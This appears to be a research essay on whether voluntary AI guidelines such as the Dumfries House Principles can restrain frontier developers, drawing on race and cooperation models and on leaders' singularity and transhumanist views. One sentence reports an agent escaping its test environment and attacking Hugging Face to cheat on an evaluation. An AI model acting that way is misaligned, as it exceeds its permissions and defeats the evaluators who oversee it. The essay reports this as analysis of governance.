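# Can AI governance guidelines bind the few frontier developers, including those with singularity or transhumanist goals?

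## Who the frontier developers are and what it means to bind them

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings leaders together for private discussion, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them. Under the principles, humans must always control the technology because the "stakes are ultimate", as quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). However, the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

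Governments, charities, scientists and companies have published many guidelines on how to build AI, but only a few companies can build the most advanced systems. Some of their leaders have said they want a singularity, a hypothesised period in which AI improves itself or its successors so fast that human life changes beyond prediction. Some favour transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. It is far from clear whether guidelines without penalties change what these companies do once compliance becomes expensive. Answering this question requires a list of the companies and a test of what counts as binding them.

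### The developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that can train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts five as the largest in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. All five are American or have American owners. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, while the other three are parts of larger ones.

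Almost all the other frontier developers are Chinese. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, which makes Qwen; DeepSeek; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which makes GLM. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) used all four as examples of developers that release open weights, which anyone can download and run. Claude and GPT are closed models, so customers can use them only through a service that the developer controls.

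Whether the Chinese four belong on the list depends on how broadly one reads "near". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) recorded that on one widely used index, the four best models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. That is close enough to count them, since a gap of a few months matters little to a rule meant to last for years. Amazon is a borderline case because it released the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Nvidia also took part in the Dumfries House meeting, but it matters mainly because it makes the chips most of the others depend on.

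### Why there are so few

The main barrier is computing capacity, or compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates for the most expensive training run to date, the computation that produces a finished model. By July 2026 the figure was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a much larger increase, about sixtyfold since GPT-4. Poleg's chart covers only models for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, so it may well omit the most expensive runs, and "hundreds of millions" is best read as a minimum.

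The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, by Epoch AI's estimate, and only about $500 million of that went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Spending has climbed steeply since then. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to calculations in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x* (You, 2026). The 2026 figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as research.

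Much of this money ends up in data centres. One that draws a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the demand of a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Construction takes about two years. The biggest data centres now approach a gigawatt, and the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In an older breakdown of the cost of developing a frontier model, Epoch AI put hardware at 47–67%, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. Getting enough electricity to one place is probably a bigger constraint on developers than its price. The staff share is surprisingly large for such a capital-heavy business, and it reflects how few people know how to do the work.

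Revenue then widens the gap, because it pays for the next round of chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Chips are distributed about as unevenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The group of frontier developers is not fixed. Epoch AI has pointed out that most AI compute probably does not go to the top developers, although their share may grow quickly. Cloud companies own much of it and rent it out. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. A newcomer with enough money could do the same. Newcomers can also save on research, since a competitor that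 learns what worked at the frontier can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost.

### How far the open models trail

If only the leading developers kept a rule, its effect would depend on how quickly others caught up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures fluctuate. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Earlier flagship releases trailed by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses a different index, gives an average lag of four months for the first part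 of 2026.

The lag is longer in hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) placed Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that far behind can still do damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues described, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 per version.

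If every closed developer stopped tomorrow and the open ones kept their present pace, downloadable models would match today's public frontier in roughly three to seven months. The true figure is probably higher, because Raschka cautions that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and followers who save money by learning from leaders might slow down with nobody ahead of them. Even so, a rule that bound only the American companies would gain months, or perhaps a year or two, and after that its value would depend on what the Chinese developers did.

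### What it means to bind a developer

Rules for AI take several legal forms. A guideline, such as the Dumfries House Principles, is a published statement of how AI should be developed that carries no legal penalty. A voluntary commitment is a specific promise that a named company has made in public without a legal duty to keep it. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a pact between President Trump and six companies, rests on such promises. A safety framework is a company's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A law is a rule that a court or regulator can punish people or companies for breaking.

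To bind a developer is to make it act differently than it otherwise would have, when doing so requires some sacrifice. This test is more useful than the ordinary sense of the word, in which only the law is binding. Under it, a promise can be binding even if no court enforces it, and a statute can fail to be if the fine is small enough for a company to pay and carry on.

The evidence that counts comes from cases where a rule caused a developer to delay a product, give up revenue or let a competitor get ahead. A company that signs a pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities has not changed its conduct if it had already been testing them for years. Adding a paragraph to a web page to follow a guideline is a change, but one so easy that it shows little about what the company would do once it had a finished model and a rival was about to release one.

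That last condition is the hard one to establish, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the rule. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing their releases over security risks. Such a delay is costly, so it meets half of the test. But a company might delay because of its own safety framework, pressure from officials, fear of lawsuits, or its engineers' judgment that the model was not ready, and only some of these would mean that a rule had bound it.

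Binding is also a matter of degree. A developer might follow a rule that delays it by two weeks but break the same rule if following it meant losing its lead. A binding rule isn't necessarily a good one either, since a company could make real sacrifices to comply with a requirement that does nothing for safety.

### Four ways a rule can take hold

A developer may keep a rule because it agrees with it. Agreement needs no enforcement and works where nobody is watching, which matters a great deal for research done behind closed doors. But convictions differ between companies and shift within them. A leader who thinks that faster AI will save lives can fully understand a guideline on caution and still reject it. And if the developer would have behaved the same way without the rule, the rule did not bind it in the strict sense. Agreement binds when the rule changed someone's mind, or when people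 settled on it in calm conditions and then kept to it under pressure.

Self-interest can also bind developers. Customers may prefer a supplier with a record of careful testing, good researchers may refuse to work anywhere else, and a common standard may spare every developer the expense of a scandal. Developers follow this kind of rule without inspection, but only while it benefits them.

When a developer would gain by breaking a rule, fear of a penalty can still lead it to comply. The penalty may be a fine, a lost government contract, a lawsuit or the resignation of key staff. For it to work, somebody must be able to detect the breach, somebody must be willing to punish it, and the expected loss must exceed the expected gain. Breaches are hard to detect inside a private research programme. It is even harder to make the expected loss large enough when a developer believes it is a few months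 from superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, because almost any fine looks small compared with what it expects to gain.

Finally, a developer may be physically unable to break the rule, because it can't carry out a large training run without enough chips or electricity. This is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on what the developer's leaders believe or stand to gain, but it relies on whoever controls the chips and on how well they can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one.

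Guidelines are at a disadvantage in this scheme because, by definition, they carry no legal penalty, and they can't physically shut down a data centre. Until a legislature or a chip supplier adopts them, they have to rely on agreement and self-interest, or on informal penalties from customers, staff and the public.

### Why small numbers cut both ways

Having only a few developers makes some of this easier. The reception for the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace brought together participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which would be impossible in an industry of thousands of firms. A small group is also easier to watch. A data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars and takes two years to build is hard to hide, and outsiders can already follow the industry's use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)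 presents estimates for five of the top developers.

But each member of so small a group matters more. If one of a thousand firms ignores a standard, the rest still make up nearly the whole market, whereas one firm out of five can undo most of what the others achieve by complying. That firm also gains more by ignoring the standard, because its main rivals are holding back. The leader is only about three months ahead of the next developer, so a three-month pause is enough to lose first place. It therefore also matters which developers are absent. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement doesn't name Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer among the contributors, though it says "other major technology companies" took part.

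Axios described something like this in the summer of 2026, with Chinese labs advancing in cyber capabilities while some American ones held back. Zhipu, the Chinese company gaining ground, also showed some restraint. It at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Still, by October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for hacking.

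### Two hypothetical developers

Developers differ in ways that determine which of these constraints can bind them. Two hypothetical companies, neither based on a real one, illustrate the differences.

The commercial developer is a listed company that sells many customers access to its models and needs the income to pay for the next generation of chips. Its shareholders can sell their shares and its customers can leave. Its executives may want a singularity or may never have thought much about it.

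The mission-driven lab is private, and its founder controls it. It aims directly at superintelligence, which its founder considers more important than any profit along the way. Investors who share that purpose fund the lab. It has no products or customers, so it has no sales to lose, and it has no share price to protect. But like the commercial developer, it needs advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and a few hundred rare specialists.

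## When keeping to a rule is worth it to a developer

Both hypothetical developers can obey a burdensome rule and lose ground to rivals, or break it and accept the consequences. A simple inequality shows what this choice depends on. It is an illustration, much cruder than the published models of AI races, and its numbers are not estimates.

### A condition for compliance

Suppose a developer places value V on being the first to build some decisive system, and breaking the rule adds w to its chance of being first. Breaking the rule is then worth w·V to the developer on average.

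Against this the developer weighs its losses. With probability p somebody catches the breach and imposes a penalty L, which costs p·L on average. The developer also expects to lose some reputation, staff and customers, worth R. Finally, the breach may raise the chance of a catastrophe by d. If the developer regards a catastrophe as a loss of H, that costs it d·H. It keeps the rule when

**p·L + R + d·H ≥ w·V**

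Suppose w is 0.1 and V is $1 trillion. The gain from breaking the rule is then $100 billion, and a $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would be one hundred-thousandth of that. To deter a breach by itself, a fine would have to reach $100 billion if detection were certain, or $400 billion if regulators caught one breach in four. Few companies could pay that much. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company that can't lose more than it is able to pay will probably give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

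If R alone had to make keeping to the rule worthwhile, it would also need to reach $100 billion, about ten times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A commercial developer with many large customers might conceivably lose that much. The mission-driven lab has no customers, so nearly all of its R would come from specialists who might resign.

Fear of catastrophe can be a stronger deterrent. If the breach adds one percentage point to the risk, H has to be $10 trillion for the expected loss to reach $100 billion. A developer that counts only its own stake, the $1 trillion it hoped to win, would hold back only if the breach added at least ten percentage points. The terms can also reach $100 billion together. A $20 billion penalty with even odds of detection contributes $10 billion, lost business contributes $30 billion, and half a percentage point of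 added risk with H at $12 trillion contributes $60 billion.

A small fine can still enforce a rule that barely affects a developer's chance of winning. If the developer values winning at $1 trillion, a $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed is enough when breaking the rule raises that chance by no more than one in a million. This might be true of a duty to publish a document.

If d·H alone is enough to restrain a developer, the rule has not bound it. The rule can still matter by changing what the developer expects its rivals to do, which affects both w and d.

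### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every developer makes this calculation at once. In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

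A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e·n), or stay at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

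With µ and the enmity e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Halving e removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. A higher µ also helps, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and µ at 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. These patterns have exceptions; for example, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

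The result on information, which seems to count against transparency, depends heavily on the set-up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lists among the known influences on risk a finding that publishing capabilities makes a race safer unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once, so none of them can use what it learns to answer a rival's restraint with its own.

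### The number of rivals and the size of the prize

The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same pressures and measures them in months. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

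| Situation | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize half as dependent on speed | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% in the row for three labs are inputs. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the contest until three labs would choose to race at that speed. The differences between the rows are more informative than the figures themselves, but they would also change with other assumptions.

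The model also shows why the labs go so fast. A racing lab delays another month only if doing so reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, and 0.5 arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. In the inequality, w·V is therefore the main reason the labs go so fast, and d·H is too small because much of the harm falls on others.

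If one lab slows down alone, it achieves far less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. The White House accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties or speed limit, and Gan concludes from the model that it would not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing faster.

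*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In its model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

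### The unilateralist's curse

A shared rule can fail even if every developer means well. Suppose that six developers agree to hold back and that each independently has a 0.1 chance of breaking the agreement. The probability that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so the probability that at least one breaks it is 0.47. That probability would be 0.27 with three developers and 0.65 with ten.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The paper considers agents who care only about the common good, each of whom acts if it thinks the action would do more good than harm. Each agent judges with some random error, so the action is taken if even the most optimistic agent favors it. If the action's net harm equals one standard deviation of that error, the chance that somebody takes it reaches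 about 50% with four agents. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so but had not.

Real developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their mistakes are probably correlated. That lowers the chance of a first breach below 0.47, but several developers may then break the rule together. A visible breach by one would also give the others a reason to follow.

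A careful agent can partly escape the curse by considering what being the only one in favour would suggest about its own judgement. In the paper's example, the apparent benefit an agent should require before acting rises from 0.54 standard deviations with two agents to 1 with four. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility and is not a general flaw of collective action. That is fair in theory, but a founder who has spent years defying sceptics may find it hard to treat being alone as evidence of error.

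Agents can also obey a law or a group decision while still disagreeing with it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The curse also works in reverse. If a good agreement takes effect only when everyone signs, a single mistaken pessimist can block it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

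Whether developers can keep a common rule depends on what each would do if it were sure the others would keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each would hold back if it were sure the other would, and races only out of fear of being left behind. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and only one number differs between the two games.

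| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back defects for the payoff of 5. In the assurance game, holding back is worthwhile if the rival will do so with a probability of at least two-thirds. Two developers that each trust the other at 0.9 exceed that threshold. If there are six developers, and one defector is enough to spoil the others' restraint, each needs all five of its rivals to hold back. If each rival does so with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five do is 0.59, which is below two-thirds.

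The inequality helps to tell the two games apart. When rivals hold back, a developer that breaks the rule gains a larger advantage, so w rises, but it also creates a new danger, so d rises too. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if the prize outweighs the danger, and in an assurance game if it doesn't. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states are in an assurance game, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each side would rather cooperate than win it. This argument holds only for governments or companies that believe in the danger.

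Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust that others will cooperate, large gains from cooperating together, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large losses if everybody cheats. Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation, and this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. But they warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. A developer that expects to win outright within a year has little reason to fear retaliation after that.

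Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive the type of game from the level of danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the better firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the danger of racing:

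- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent restraint is not an equilibrium.
- If λ lies between that and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable, as in an assurance game.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In one example, λ is 0.9, and the values of g (0.5), α (2) and β (1) put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off if both held back. Yet a firm slightly ahead earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races on, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

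Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In the middle range, when each firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats a related case, in which firms would stop if and only if their rivals did. With poor monitoring, they end up in a war of attrition. This is a better guide to frontier AI than the one-off choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, since developers do watch and respond to each other. It suggests that what rivals know about unreleased models matters more than what they know about released ones.

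### Promises with a penalty attached

If mutual trust is too weak, developers could promise to be careful and agree to punish anyone who breaks the promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled this with pairs of developers who work either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and, in their main example, 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out its gains. At that speed, when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer does better by working unsafely, even though the group would do better if everyone worked safely. Below that range unsafe work is better for the group too, and above it safe work is also better for the individual developer.

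Before each race, two developers may pledge to work safely, and the pledge counts only if both make it. Developers who refuse aren't punished, but some of the others respond by working unsafely too. Those who pledge and then cheat are slowed down as punishment. Over many rounds, developers copy whichever strategies do best. Allowing pledges increased safe work in much of the range where interests conflict, without suppressing risk-taking where it was useful. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers still pledged and cheated.

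The model's standard punishment is severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. A milder punishment that slowed the cheat only to the speed of careful developers gave weaker results. The penalty reduces w by taking away the cheat's lead, so it can deter a developer no matter how large V is, which a fine in dollars can't do. Few voluntary commitments in the real world carry a comparable penalty.

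An experiment with people casts some doubt on how well threats work in a close race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, better-paid unsafe ones. Unsafe steps increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

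In an analysis of 338 participants that was not planned in advance, the state of the race did predict unsafe play. People were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, and those who had started unsafely tended to continue. Falling behind also encouraged unsafe play, but less consistently. The participants were not executives, and the setback threatened only the player's own earnings, so the experiment tested something closer to a fine than to a shared catastrophe. Still, it suggests that a rival's conduct may matter more than a heavier penalty. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with AI models as the players. The models differed widely, and a model could recall the rules well yet track the race poorly, so such simulations cannot yet replace human evidence.

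### Doubts about the race

These models mostly assume that coming first is worth a great deal, which may be wrong. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may wait too long before deploying AI, each hoping to learn from the others' experiments. When competitors catch up within a few months and customers can switch, several developers may share the prize, and V shrinks for each of them. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its findings at once, so nobody can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. This objection is strong for a commercial developer but much weaker for a lab whose founder expects the first superintelligence to put its owner permanently ahead.

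Whether a developer races also depends partly on its beliefs, since w, V and H are all its own estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of rivalry between states, finds that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt widens the conditions under which a pause makes sense, as does a smaller advantage for the winner. Beliefs about rivals can matter as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. Correcting a mistaken belief may therefore achieve more than a fine, though in an assurance game a false belief that everyone else is racing soon leads everyone to race.

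Developers that fear a catastrophe may also restrain themselves, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when the danger is high enough. But fear restrains a developer only if the developer thinks its restraint would make the world safer. A developer that expects a rival to build the same system a few months later will estimate d to be close to zero, however large its H. That may be why the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model keep racing towards something they expect to be bad for them.

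Askell and colleagues expected that motives other than profit would nearly always favour caution. This is plausible for a founder who fears a catastrophe. But a founder who sees superintelligence as the company's purpose may put V so high, or H so low, that no realistic penalty would make keeping to the rule worthwhile.

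## What singularity and transhumanist goals change

In the condition for compliance, V is how much a developer values winning and H is how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Both depend on what the developer hopes superintelligence will bring. Several leaders of frontier developers have long said publicly that they want or expect something much larger than a successful product.

### What the developers have said

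In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected conflict between any two species that both want to dominate the planet. Without a merge, he wrote, humans might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He wrote that the merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the process probably couldn't be stopped, but also called for worldwide coordination.

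Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes the essay's prediction that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that the merge happens slowly. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Altman told a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days before the podcast, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

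Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, used the bootloader image before Altman did, but to express worry. In 2014 he posted that he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016, makes brain implants. Its first patients are people with paralysis, but Musk has described the long-term aim as symbiosis with AI.

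The evidence about the views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is second-hand. Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds, and cites the quarrel as one reason he helped found OpenAI. This is one side's account, and Musk is a competitor. Torres (2026), a philosopher and leading critic of such views, writes in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that Page has "reportedly" called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

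Ray Kurzweil, whom Page recruited to Google in 2012, popularised the singularity in a 2005 book. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Ben Goertzel, who leads the AI project SingularityNET, calls his view cosmism. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) describes cosmism as the view that AGI should benefit the cosmos as a whole, and that morally superior beings might do this better than humans. Goertzel wants "legacy humans" to decide for themselves whether to continue in the new world. Hugo de Garis, another AGI researcher, has suggested that such a world may be worth creating even if it eliminates legacy humans.

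Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who doesn't run a frontier developer, has given one of the plainest defences of successionism, the view that the replacement of humanity by AI minds could be a good outcome. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can get it to agree on a plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable and thinks people should prepare for it instead of resisting. His first claim assumes that binding rules will fail, which is the point in dispute. Even if all four claims are true, succession could still be a bad outcome.

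Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, holds that technology should advance as fast as possible. Its founders said they had no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sympathises with the movement, made a more conventional case in 2023, based on saving lives. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die for lack of AI is a form of murder.

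### How common such goals are

Two surveys have counted the stated goals of AGI projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched publications, websites and press articles for every active project and found 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the search in 2020, adding the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72. They also recoded the goals of Baum's 45 projects by their own rules.

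| Stated goal | Baum's 45 projects, recoded | 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to humanity | 19 (42%) | 38 (53%) |
| Knowledge or intellectual achievement | 23 (51%) | 26 (36%) |
| Transhumanist | 2 (4%) | 5 (7%) |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 (7%) | 3 (4%) |
| Animal welfare | 2 (4%) | 3 (4%) |
| Profit | 1 (2%) | 3 (4%) |
| None identified | 10 (22%) | 18 (25%) |

The shares total more than 100% because some projects stated several goals. The rise in transhumanist projects is smaller than it looks, since the wider search also found a third one that was already active in 2017. None of the five transhumanist projects in 2020 was among the six largest, which included DeepMind and OpenAI.

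These figures predate ChatGPT, and most of the projects were tiny, some of them one person's hobby. They also cover only what projects said in public about the purpose of their AGI. To count as transhumanist, a project had to state that it was building AGI to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. OpenAI isn't among the five, although Altman had published *The Merge* three years earlier. The profit row also shows that stated goals can miss motives, because only three projects stated profit as a goal while 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The surveys therefore show that few projects had made transhumanism their official purpose, but not how many leaders or employees held such views privately.

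### Enhancing, merging and being succeeded

Discussions of transhumanism often run together three aims that have very different implications for a principle such as "humans remain in control".

Enhancement means making people healthier, longer-lived or more capable while they remain recognisably human. Torres criticises Silicon Valley but does not object to pacemakers, cochlear implants or the electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease. Some forms of enhancement, such as embryo editing, raise serious objections, but none requires handing decisions to an AI. A founder who hopes to live to 200 can therefore accept an off switch, though they may resent a long delay.

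Merging is harder to judge because the word covers so much. A paralysed patient who types through a brain implant is still in charge. If the implant also contained an AI that made most of the wearer's choices, a human would be in control in name only. The most extreme version is uploading, or copying a mind into a computer. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to do this. The phrase "humans remain in control" doesn't specify whether an uploaded person counts as a human, or which humans it refers to. If only a few rich people could merge, as Torres expects, they might control superintelligence while everyone else lost all say over it.

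Some people favour merging humans with machines because they want humans to stay in control. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay on the blog Hyperdimensional, argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster. Someone who believes this could sincerely sign a pledge to keep humans in control and then cite that pledge to support a brain-interface company.

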